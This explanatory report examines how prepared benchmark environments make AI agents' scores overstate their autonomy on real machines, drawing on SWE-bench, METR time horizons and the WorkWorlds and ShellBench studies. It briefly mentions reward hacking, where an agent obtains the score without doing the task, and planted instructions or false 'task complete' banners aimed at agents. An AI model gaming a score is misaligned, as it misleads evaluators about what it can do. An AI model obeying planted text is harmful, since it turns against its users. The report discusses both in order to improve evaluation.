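# How differences between environments separate AI agents' test scores from their autonomy in the field

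## Agents, benchmarks and the environments they run in

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a company's software. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues distinguish agents from chatbots by what a user can hand over to them. A chatbot replies to questions and instructions, while an agent can inspect files, run commands and create or change documents during a long task. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) treat the distinction as a matter of degree. They consider a system more of an agent the more complex its surroundings are, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model itself, rather than a fixed program, determines the next step.

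Much of the evidence about what agents can do comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Each task has an environment, which is everything the agent can observe or change while it works, including files, software, settings, permissions, records and other people. Test builders choose that environment, configure it so that the task can be done, and restore it after every attempt. Users later run the same agent on laptops, company networks and websites that vary and were set up for other purposes. An agent that scores well in environments its testers prepared may do less well elsewhere, and the size of that gap matters to anyone using a test score to judge what the agent could do on its own.

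Agents can nonetheless do substantial work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the strongest agents could complete software tasks that take a human expert about a working week. It draws on new measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

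### Model, scaffold and container

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, or harness, which *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) defines as the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a description of the available tools. The model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it in the environment and adds the output to the model's next input. This loop continues until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Scaffolds have a large effect on both accuracy and cost (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), so a benchmark score measures the model and scaffold together.

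Within an agent's environment, *SWE-World* (2026) distinguishes the file system, which holds the project's files, from the terminal, through which the agent can list, search and edit them. A terminal alone usually cannot run the project's programs or tests, because the other software they depend on is missing. A container, which is an isolated software environment, supplies that software. It starts from a saved image, a fixed copy of all the files, libraries and settings a program needs. A virtual machine also supplies the software, but does so by simulating an entire computer.

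### One run, from start to reset

Suppose an open-source library for handling dates rejects 29 February in leap years. A user reports this in an issue, a public note on the project's page, and the maintainers fix it through a pull request, a proposed change to the code. SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns real cases like this into test tasks. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) counts 2,294 of these tasks, drawn from 12 Python projects.

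1. A control program starts a fresh container from the saved image. The image holds the repository, meaning the project's full set of files, as it stood before the maintainers' repair.
2. The scaffold gives the model the text of the issue and asks for a fix.
3. The agent searches the code, edits files and runs commands until it stops or hits a limit.
4. The control program runs the project's tests on the result, including the ones that came with the maintainers' own repair. The attempt succeeds if the agent's changes apply cleanly and the tests pass, as *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) sets out.
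5. The control program throws the container away. The next attempt starts from the same image, so nothing the agent did carries over.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes evaluations with six independent runs for each task, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take around a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. This is partly because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair, and partly because reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent obtains the score without doing the task.

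### What the builders have already settled

Before the agent reads the report about 29 February, the builders have already dealt with most of the possible problems unrelated to leap years.

- The bug has a known fix. SWE-bench draws only on pull requests that maintainers accepted, that link to a real issue and that include changes to the tests.
- The tests run, and they detect the bug. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes the usual check: builders run the tests before and after the maintainers' repair and keep the task only if they fail the first time and pass the second.
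- The dependencies, the other software that the library relies on, are in place and in versions that work together. The images in *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) contain all of them, so no test has to download anything, and the builders keep separate starting images for three major versions of Java.
- The relevant files are present and the instructions are adequate. For SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks, OpenAI had three annotators examine each task and removed those with vague issues, misleading tests or fragile environments.
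- The agent has permission to open, change and run whatever the fix requires, without a password or anyone's approval.
- Nobody else is working on the project. The snapshot stays as it is until the agent changes it.

Getting a project ready to run in a benchmark can take a lot of work. For *SWE-Compass* (2025), a benchmark built from real pull requests, a script read each project's configuration files and tried to build a working container from them. About 2% of these builds succeeded at first. Thirty experts then went through the build logs, fixed missing dependencies, version conflicts and mismatches with the operating system, and ended up with about 4,000 working images. The 2% success rate gives an idea of how much trouble the builders removed before any agent started work. It isn't an estimate of how often a capable agent would fail at the same job, because a script did those first builds.

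Even an environment taken from real use goes through this process. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks*, 2026) takes real tasks from sessions in which people were programming with an AI and sets them up on cleaned-up machines. Its environment builder has instructions to restore the scene "SELECTIVELY" by installing what redoing the task plausibly needs, skipping the rest, and making sure that the tests run with the network switched off.

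Preparing an agent's environment in advance arguably makes a test more realistic. When METR (2025) tested agents on real pull requests, its staff built and checked a development environment for each task so that agents could start without installing anything. Human maintainers already have a working set-up, and METR wanted to give agents a comparable one. The comparison is sound for an agent that joins a maintainer on a machine that already works, but much weaker for an agent sent to a system that nobody has set up for it.

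### Why builders standardise

The first reason is reproducibility. Other people can reproduce a published score only if they have the same files, software versions and tests, and even small irregularities can prevent it. *SWE-rebench V2* gives the example of projects in the programming language Scala, where the order and names of tests in the printed output can vary between runs, making the output hard to read reliably by machine. *AI Agents That Matter* reported pervasive reproducibility problems in evaluations on the benchmarks WebArena and HumanEval, and found that inconsistent evaluation had inflated accuracy estimates.

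Standardisation also makes comparisons between agents fair. If one agent gets a machine with a working date library and another gets one where the library will not load, the difference in their scores is not evidence that either agent is better. Comparisons on equal terms were rare until recently. Kapoor and colleagues chose nine benchmarks and nine models, and found that earlier researchers had run four or more of those models with the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

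Kapoor and colleagues built a system that automatically starts, configures and shuts down hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, a little under two dollars each. Paying a person to read and grade every result would probably cost several times as much, so evaluation on this scale depends on tests that a program can score, and those tests need an environment to run in.

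The drawback of a standardised benchmark is that it holds the environment constant. It can show which of two agents does better in a given set of containers, but it doesn't directly measure how either would perform with an older version of a library or with tests that fail to start.

### The time horizon

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare because the tasks differ. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as a common unit. They fitted a curve relating an agent's chance of success on a task to the time human experts take to complete it. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

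To estimate how long a task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable human times, it relies on estimates. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing custom graphics chip code to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours. Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure.

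The fitted curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In the formula that METR (2026) gives, success depends on the difference between the logarithms of two times, which simplifies to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if the slope is 1, and half an hour if it is 0.5. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

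The name misleads people because a horizon of 8 hours describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also compares agents with people who have little background knowledge of the project, such as new hires, rather than people who have maintained the code for years. The odds of success vary between tasks of similar length, so 50% does not mean even odds on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

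The estimates are also rough. In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When it recalculated as if the model had made no mistakes on tasks under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, because the curve could then be steeper. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend is more reliable than the individual values. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people, however, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

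METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It calculates its margins of error by resampling groups of related tasks, single tasks and attempts. Because each task comes with its own prepared environment, the margins reflect differences among those environments, but not how results would change if the same tasks were run on unprepared machines.

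The original suite's tasks have since become too short for the best agents, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with far longer tasks. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months on the figures Faisal reports, although most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

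### Field autonomy

Field autonomy is the ability to complete work without human help in environments that were not set up for a test. In a typical benchmark run, no person is there to step in, so the agent completes any successful task on its own. At work, an agent can also succeed with human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that, of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

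More recent figures from OpenAI count only research tasks that agents completed without intervention. For tasks that would take a human two to four hours, the share completed this way rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase does not measure capability alone.

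Differences between environments can explain only part of the apparently large gap between a time horizon of about a working week and a score of 46% on tasks of a few hours. Researchers' everyday assignments seldom come with a ready-made test of success, and they often assume knowledge that the agent lacks. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, even when the tasks are equally long. To isolate the effect of the environment, an experimenter would have to keep the agent and the task the same and change only the machine.

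## What environmental heterogeneity is and why it could inflate scores

Environmental heterogeneity means differences between environments that change an agent's chance of success at the same task. For example, an agent might repair a leap-year bug 19 times out of 20 in a benchmark container, less often on a company laptop with an older version of a dependency, and never on a server where it has no permission to run the tests.

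### Success as a function of the environment

Let *p*(*a*, *t*, *e*) be the probability that agent *a* completes task *t* in environment *e*. The agent includes its scaffold, and the task consists of a goal and a standard for judging whether the agent has met it. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark score similarly, but adds the scoring method as a fourth input. The three-input version assumes that every site applies the same standard.

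If *p* changes when only *e* changes, the environments are heterogeneous for that agent and task. Another agent might have the same *p* in all of them. For example, a program without a command line may stop an agent that works only through text but cause no trouble for one that reads the screen. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) make the same point about tasks in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, where a success probability measures difficulty relative to a particular agent.

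A test score can mislead about the field because the test environments are easier on average. The size of this mean shift is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim T}[p(a,t,e)] - \mathbb{E}_{e \sim F}[p(a,t,e)]$$

where *T* is the range of environments that test builders use and *F* is the range in which people will later use the agent, each weighted by how often it occurs. If Δ is positive, the test overstates average success in the field.

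A score can also mislead by hiding between-environment variance, which is the variance of *p* across *F*. Either this variance or a mean shift can occur without the other. If every field environment cut an agent's success from 0.9 to 0.7, the shift would be 0.2 and the variance would be zero. If success were 0.9 at half of all sites and 0.5 at the other half, and the builders had sampled sites fairly, there would be variance but no shift. A benchmark that runs each task in a single environment cannot show this variance.

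The idea is older than language-model agents. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers programs that learn by trial and error, measures generalisation as the gap between performance in the contexts used for training and in a separate set used for testing. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to agents that operate apps through the screen. It compares success in one fixed version of an app with success across a mixture of versions, and finds that testing on the fixed version alone makes agents look more reliable than they are.

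Both quantities depend on the choice of *F*. A hospital's machines and a software start-up's machines are different populations, and an agent could have a large mean shift for one and none for the other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as a property of an agent, a stated range of conditions and a test design together, not of the benchmark alone.

### Ten environments

Suppose a company uses the same agent at ten sites, for tasks of about equal difficulty. Attempts at a given site are independent of each other. The sites differ as follows.

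| Number of sites | Chance of success at one task | Chance that five tasks in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The mean success rate is 0.73, and the standard deviation between sites is 0.33. A tester who picks a typical site, one of the six good ones, and makes 1,000 attempts there will report a rate of about 0.95, with a standard error below 0.01. That rate is correct for the site but 0.22 above the company's average, and another 1,000 attempts there would not close the gap.

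Milletarì and Kundu use the law of total variance to separate differences between tasks from the luck of individual runs. The same formula works for sites. For one attempt at a randomly chosen site, it gives

$$\underbrace{0.1971}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.1106}_{\text{between sites}} + \underbrace{0.0865}_{\text{run to run}}$$

Differences between sites therefore make up 56% of the variance, and averaging repeated runs at one site reduces only the other 44%. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks, called the intraclass correlation. In their example, two agents both score 73%, but the share is 0.66 for one and 0.30 for the other. The first agent's results on a given task are fairly consistent, while the second's often change from run to run.

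If all five tasks arise at one randomly chosen site, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.50, because the failures are concentrated at a few sites and the others have long runs of success. Calculating the chance from the average success rate gives 0.73⁵ = 0.21, which would be correct if the site were chosen again at random for each task. Milletarì and Kundu give the general rule, which is to calculate the chance of repeated success within each group before taking the average.

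For the same reason, retries help less than the average success rate suggests. If the agent's success rate were 0.73 at every site, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts would be 0.999. At a random site among these ten, the chance is 0.87, because retries don't help at the site where the agent always fails. But even one result at an unfamiliar site is very informative. The chance that the next task there succeeds rises from 0.73 to 0.88 after a success and falls to 0.32 after a failure.

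Differences between sites don't inflate scores on average unless the selection favors sites where the agent does well. If a tester picked one site at random, the expected score would equal the overall average of 0.73, although the actual score would be too high six times in ten. If the builders dropped the site where the agent always fails, perhaps because they couldn't get the tests to run there, the average of the other nine would be 0.81. If they also dropped the site where it scores 0.20, the average would be 0.89.

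### Telling it apart from other causes

An agent can do worse in the field than in a test for reasons other than differences between environments. In principle, the following comparisons separate those reasons from the effects of environmental differences.

| Cause | Example with the date library | Comparison that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental heterogeneity | An older dependency on a laptop breaks the agent's fix | Same agent and task in different environments |
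| Task difficulty | The fix requires a new way of storing every date | Success is low in all environments |
| Run-to-run variance | The agent chooses a good approach on some attempts only | Repeated runs from the same starting state |
| Vague instructions | The user writes only that dates are broken | Same environment with a full description of the bug |
| Leaked test data | The model's training data included the maintainers' fix | Same container with a new, unpublished bug |
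| Deliberate attack | Someone plants instructions to the agent in a code comment | Same environment without the planted text |

When an agent always fails at one site, the cause is hard to diagnose because repeated runs there show no variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time gets 0.81, and one that never succeeds gets a perfect 1. The paper measures robustness to the environment separately, by comparing accuracy before and after changes such as reordered data fields or renamed parameters. Only a comparison between environments can identify the site as the problem. A tester who had seen no other site would probably conclude that the task was too hard for the agent.

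Random faults can be either run-to-run variance or a difference between environments. Mustahsan and colleagues list slow responses and rate limits among the sources of run-to-run variance, which is right as long as a server is equally likely to fail on every run. If one company's server times out twice as often as another's, that is a difference between environments. The two are harder to separate when agents search the live web, because the search results can change from one run to the next. For this reason, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a wrong outcome alone is not enough to blame the model.

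Suppose an agent fails at a site because releasing software there involves a procedure that the staff know but nobody has written down. A capable new employee would fail too. The agent's failure still counts as heterogeneity, because *p* involves no comparison with people and an agent that cannot finish the work is not autonomous there. Comparing the agent with people would instead show whether the site is hard for everyone or exposes a particular weakness of the agent.

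Newcomers matter for time horizons because METR's human times come from people with little knowledge of the project. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* recounts METR's finding that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the usual maintainers on issues from one of its internal repositories. When an unfamiliar environment slows people as well as agents, an analyst could attribute the extra hours to the task or to the environment, but attributing them to both would count them twice.

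Comparisons between kinds of work do not answer the question either. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because of poor perception. The tasks differed as well as the interface, so this gap does not measure heterogeneity.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* explains that a condition equally hard for every agent leaves their relative scores unchanged, while one that favours a particular agent can change the ranking. Both kinds of condition matter when a test is meant to measure how much an agent can do alone, because a site that stops every agent still lowers the success rate.

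Leaked test data would produce a gap between test scores and autonomy in the field even if every company's machine were an exact copy of the test container. Microsoft (2026) points out that the issues and fixes in SWE-bench are public and that models train on public code. It adds that developers train models on tasks in the benchmark's format, so scores improve faster than performance on work that looks different. Leakage could also hide the effect of heterogeneity, because a model that remembers a fix might reproduce it on an unfamiliar machine where it could not have worked it out.

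An average over *F* is not a good guide to how an agent will perform under deliberate attack, because the attacker picks conditions in which the agent will fail. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks and measure only natural variation and accidental faults. Ullrich and colleagues are less strict, and one of their app variations includes adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task is complete. Such a banner would be ordinary variation if it were outdated and a company had forgotten to remove it, but an attack if someone put it there to stop the agent.

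### The comparison with robotics

Robotics has a long-standing version of this problem. Engineers often train a robot's control program in a simulator, where failures are cheap, and then find that it does worse on the physical robot because the real sensors, delays and friction differ from the simulated ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose treating the gap between agents' benchmark and field performance as the same sim-to-real problem. They define it as

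$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing each action, and ψ is a measure of performance, taken once in simulation (*s*) and once in reality (*r*). They then divide the causes among four elements of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions made step by step.

- **Observations** are what the agent can see. Most tool-use benchmarks have requests in English. Given a request in Chinese, an agent may choose the right tool but fill in a value in Chinese that the software accepts only in English. In results that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones.
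- **Actions** are what the agent can do. A benchmark usually gives each tool a distinct name, but two servers that a company connects to its agent may both offer a tool called "search".
- **Transitions** are what happens after an action. A test tool returns its data every time, while a real service may time out on the first call, so that the agent has to notice and try again.
- **Rewards** are what counts as doing well. A benchmark may check only whether the answer is right, when the company also cares about fees and delays. An agent that calls an expensive service instead of a free one would lose no marks in the test.

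Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *AgentRobustBench*, on this division. They made 22 kinds of change to 199 short tool-use tasks and linked each kind to a bug report or a published study. In one of the bug reports, OpenAI's agent software hung because two servers had tools with the same name. Across 21 models, changes to observations lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, changes to actions by mostly 10 to 20, changes to transitions by about 30, and changes to rewards by about 40.

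These figures are not estimates of losses in the field. Apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the first tool call failed in every transition test. The ranking also depends on which changes the researchers chose. Their observation changes were typing errors and rewordings, which did little harm, but switching the language of the request more than doubled GPT-5's errors.

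The four categories also overlap. Zhou and colleagues classify misleading tool names and descriptions under rewards because they affect the choice between tools, but they could equally be observations, since the agent reads them. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead divide shifts into those in users' requests, tools, observations and whole domains. They also stress that shifts cascade, because an altered response at one step stays in the agent's history and influences every later decision. A small difference early in a long task could therefore do more damage than its size suggests.

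*G* is defined for one simulation and one reality, which suits a robot with a single body and workplace, but a software agent has a different reality at each site. In the ten-site example, a test score of 0.95 gives a gap of zero at six sites, 0.25 at two, 0.75 at one and 0.95 at the last. These gaps average to the mean shift of 0.22, which doesn't show that most sites have no gap. The proposal is more useful as a checklist of what might differ than as a single measure. It also includes a remedy from robotics, domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulated conditions during training so that real ones are less likely to be unfamiliar to the agent.

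### The argument that scores overstate autonomy

The argument that prepared environments make test scores too high has four premises, each open to a serious objection.

1. **Test environments are a narrow, selected sample.** Builders keep environments in which an agent can do the task and a program can score it. For office work, the experts who prepared tasks for Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, picked a median of nine files where an employee could see hundreds. METR has acknowledged similar limits in its own tasks, in a passage that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes: the surroundings rarely change unless the agent acts on them, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks punish a single mistake. However, selection can also make tests harder than the field. A benchmark may impose a limit on steps or, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026)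 describes, contain pop-ups and CAPTCHAs that block every agent, and a user might be able to remove such obstacles.

2. **Success depends on the features that builders select for.** A narrow sample does no harm if agents perform equally well outside it. Capable agents may be indifferent to most of what builders standardise, much as an experienced programmer can move between laptops without becoming a worse programmer.

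3. **Field environments often lack those features.** Companies have old software, missing permissions and half-finished records. But people don't send agents to machines at random. They tend to use them where they work, and a company that wants more from an agent can install the dependencies, grant the permissions and write the instructions in advance.

4. **Agents do not make up the loss on site.** An agent may fail to notice what is missing, or notice and have no means of putting it right. Clear feedback helps: in tests by Lv and colleagues on a small model, the version trained by reinforcement learning switched tools when a message named the replacement, but did worse when a tool simply returned nothing. The objection is that installing software and diagnosing errors are themselves software tasks, so the progress that raises benchmark scores should also make agents better at repairing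 their surroundings.

The size of the overstatement depends on all four at once. If every test environment has the relevant features, the mean shift is roughly

$$\Delta \approx s \times d \times (1 - r)$$

where *s* is the share of field environments that lack them, *d* is the initial loss of success in those environments, and *r* is the share of the loss that the agent makes up on site. In the ten-site example, four sites in ten fall short, and average success there is 0.40 instead of 0.95. If the agent repairs nothing, the shift is 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. An agent that made up half the loss would reduce it to 0.11, and if the company had also prepared half of the deficient sites beforehand, with the others no worse than average, it would be about 0.06.

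## Environments assembled for the task

A direct way to test the first two premises is to give an agent the same task twice, once with only the files an expert picked for it and once with everything an employee in that job could open. Hua and Lian did this in WorkWorlds and found that agents scored higher with the picked files.

### A company built before its tasks

Hua and Lian started with a company, whereas most benchmarks of office work start with a task and then collect files for it. A real business donated historical records covering regulation, manufacturing, quality control and suppliers. Hua and Lian removed identifying details and rewrote the records as those of a pharmaceutical firm called PharmaCo. Each run fixes a version of the company's materials, a date and an employee's seat (a job with its permissions), which determine what the agent can see and change. In some seats, the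 agent could open 775 files, including many unrelated to the task.

Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on past events at the company, such as auditing a supplier's change. The tasks have 72 scoring criteria, which check whether the finished document is ready for sign-off. Each expert also picked the files an agent would need for each task, as benchmark builders usually do. They could only select existing files, not summarise, rename or rearrange them. The median selection was nine files, roughly 1% of what an employee in the larger seats could open.

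Three agents, running on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each attempted every task eight times, for a total of 192 runs. On each task, an agent had everything the employee could see in four attempts and an expert's selection in the other four, two for each expert. Nothing else differed between the two conditions.

| | Experts' selections | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
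| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed once the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records opened per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |
| Tool calls before first reaching the evidence | 7.8 | 12.1 |

The agents missed 23.3% of criteria with the experts' files and 32.0% without them, an increase of more than a third. The difference of 8.7 percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. With only eight tasks, even that interval is approximate. The result does not depend on any single task, since leaving out each one in turn gives differences between 6.4 and 11.8 points.

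The agents were free to search, so the 8.7-point loss is what remained after they had done what they could to reduce it. The loss is an average over criteria rather than finished tasks, so it doesn't show whether a document that fails one criterion in nine needs a small correction or is useless.

### Why the scores fell

An agent given 775 files might never open the right one, or might open it and then lose track of it among the rest. Earlier research gives some reason to expect the second problem, because it found that irrelevant text in a long input can lower a model's performance even when the input contains the answer.

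To find out which it was, Hua and Lian listed the documents that gave sufficient evidence for each criterion, then checked the record of each run to see whether the agent had read them. Seeing a filename in a folder did not count as reading. With everything visible, the agents passed 84.2% of the criteria whose evidence they had read. They also passed 23.2% of those whose evidence they had not read, since they could sometimes reach the right answer another way.

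Suppose those two rates had stayed the same, but the agents had read the evidence as often as they did with the experts' selections. The expected pass rate would then be

$$0.904 \times 0.842 + 0.096 \times 0.232 \approx 0.784$$

Their actual rate with the experts' selections was 76.9% in the raw counts. Better access alone would therefore have been enough to close the gap, without any effect from distraction.

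This is strong evidence against a large distraction effect, but a small one is still possible. In a crowded drive, agents may mostly find the evidence for easier criteria. If so, the 84.2% comes from an easier mix of criteria than the 82.7%, and the extra files could be lowering the pass rate by a few points even though the two rates are similar. Hua and Lian treat the pass rates after agents find the evidence as descriptive only.

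The averages also hide differences in how well agents used the right documents once they had them. The experts' selections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's access to evidence by 22.3 points but its passes by only 6.9. Grok 4.6's access rose less, by 17.5 points, but its passes rose by 12.8.

Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the missed evidence. WorkWorlds set no limit on tool calls, and Hua and Lian reran the three attempts that timed out. In the scored runs, the agents ended the search themselves.

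Selecting the files in advance therefore means the test no longer measures how well agents find evidence. An expert who knows which nine files matter has already done part of the job, which helps some agents more than others. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when both had to search and by 7.7 when neither did. Hua and Lian attribute much of the wider lead to Opus being better at finding evidence. A benchmark that supplies the files would understate the difference between the two agents when they have to find the files themselves.

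People often attach the right files when they give an agent work. The score with selected files is then the relevant one, though the agent has had human help. A benchmark that reports only that score doesn't measure how much worse the agent would do if it had to find the files itself.

### Where selection hurt, and the effect of the expert

Selection did not always help. On the validation defense task, agents scored 13.0 points lower with the files the experts selected than with all the files, although they read the listed evidence equally often either way. Once they had read it, they passed 78.6% of the criteria with the selected files and 92.9% with all the files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence.

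In another task, the files one expert selected initially lacked a document that all 14 criteria depended on, possibly because the experts had merged and revised their tasks. A check before the runs caught the omission, and the expert added the document. Without the check, the task would have been nearly impossible in that environment, and the benchmark would have understated what agents can do.

Hua and Lian also report that switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average, a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. They take this as evidence that a score depends on who built the environment. Much of this difference is probably due to chance. The experts had picked the same files in three of the eight tasks, so their selections can't explain the differences there, yet one of those tasks, the shelf-life assessment, has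 the largest difference, at 13.3 points. The average is also taken over the size of each difference, regardless of direction, so random variation always pushes it above zero. A rough calculation that treats every scored criterion as an independent draw gives an average of between 6 and 7 points from chance alone. Different experts may well build environments of different difficulty, as the missing document suggests, but measuring that effect would take many more runs per selection.

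The main comparison is limited to one company and eight tasks, partly because the work is expensive. The study cost about $18,000, including about $13,000 for roughly 110 hours of experts' time. Nothing in the company changed while an agent was working, so no colleague moved a file or sent a correction. The experts' selections were also very small, and an environment with 50 or 100 relevant-looking files might produce a smaller difference or none.

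Even the full version of PharmaCo is a prepared environment in most respects. All the expected files were in place, and reviewers had confirmed that the evidence was sufficient after repairing one gap. The 8.7 points therefore measure the effect of having to find things, without the added effects of broken software, missing permissions or records that nobody kept.

### Losing information after finding it

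On ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday assistant work from the foundation behind the OpenClaw scaffold, agents seem to fail more often by omitting information they have found than by not finding it. At the benchmark's launch, Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reported that 51% of failures involved omitted information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. About 44% of all failures were therefore omissions of something the agent had found, and only about 7% were omissions of something it had not. In the full version of PharmaCo, by contrast, agents had not read the evidence in 64% of the failures where their access was known.

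*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on common kinds of request, drawn from more than 10 million that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. For each task, a developer received a short scenario and built a workspace in which it might arise, with emails, calendars, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages. The median workspace has 188 files, and some workspaces contain outdated records or phishing emails. Koc and colleagues first ran 12 models in five scaffolds, for 53,100 attempts, and later extended the results to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its attempts. It passed all three attempts at a task 48.8% of the time.

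In one task, the user wants a restaurant for dinner with friends that evening and asks for a short note naming the files that settled the budget and timing. The workspace holds 180 files. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but according to an email it is closed for a private event. Another restaurant has a table free, but at its other branch. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Of the rest, 331 failed solely because the note did not name all the required sources.

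In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) concludes that retrieving information and preserving it in the final answer are different capabilities. That is plausible, but the dinner task is weaker evidence for it than it looks from the numbers. The rubric requires five sources, including a spreadsheet of past bills and a list of vouchers, yet the booking confirmation alone gives the time, the number of guests, their allergies and the voucher's terms. An agent could have chosen correctly without opening the voucher list, so a correct choice does not show which sources it read. If it never opened the list, leaving it out of the note was accurate. Rubio-Licht's article gives no method for the 87% figure, whereas Hua and Lian checked access criterion by criterion and had two people label a sample independently.

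Even if the ShellBench percentages are right, they are compatible with the WorkWorlds result. They describe the causes of failure in one kind of environment, while Hua and Lian explain the difference between two. Even a common cause of failure contributes nothing to that difference if it is equally common in both. PharmaCo also had many failures of this sort. With the experts' selections, where evidence was easy to find, agents had already read the evidence in 68% of the failures with known access. Those failures would have occurred in either environment, and the crowded one added failures in which agents never found the evidence.

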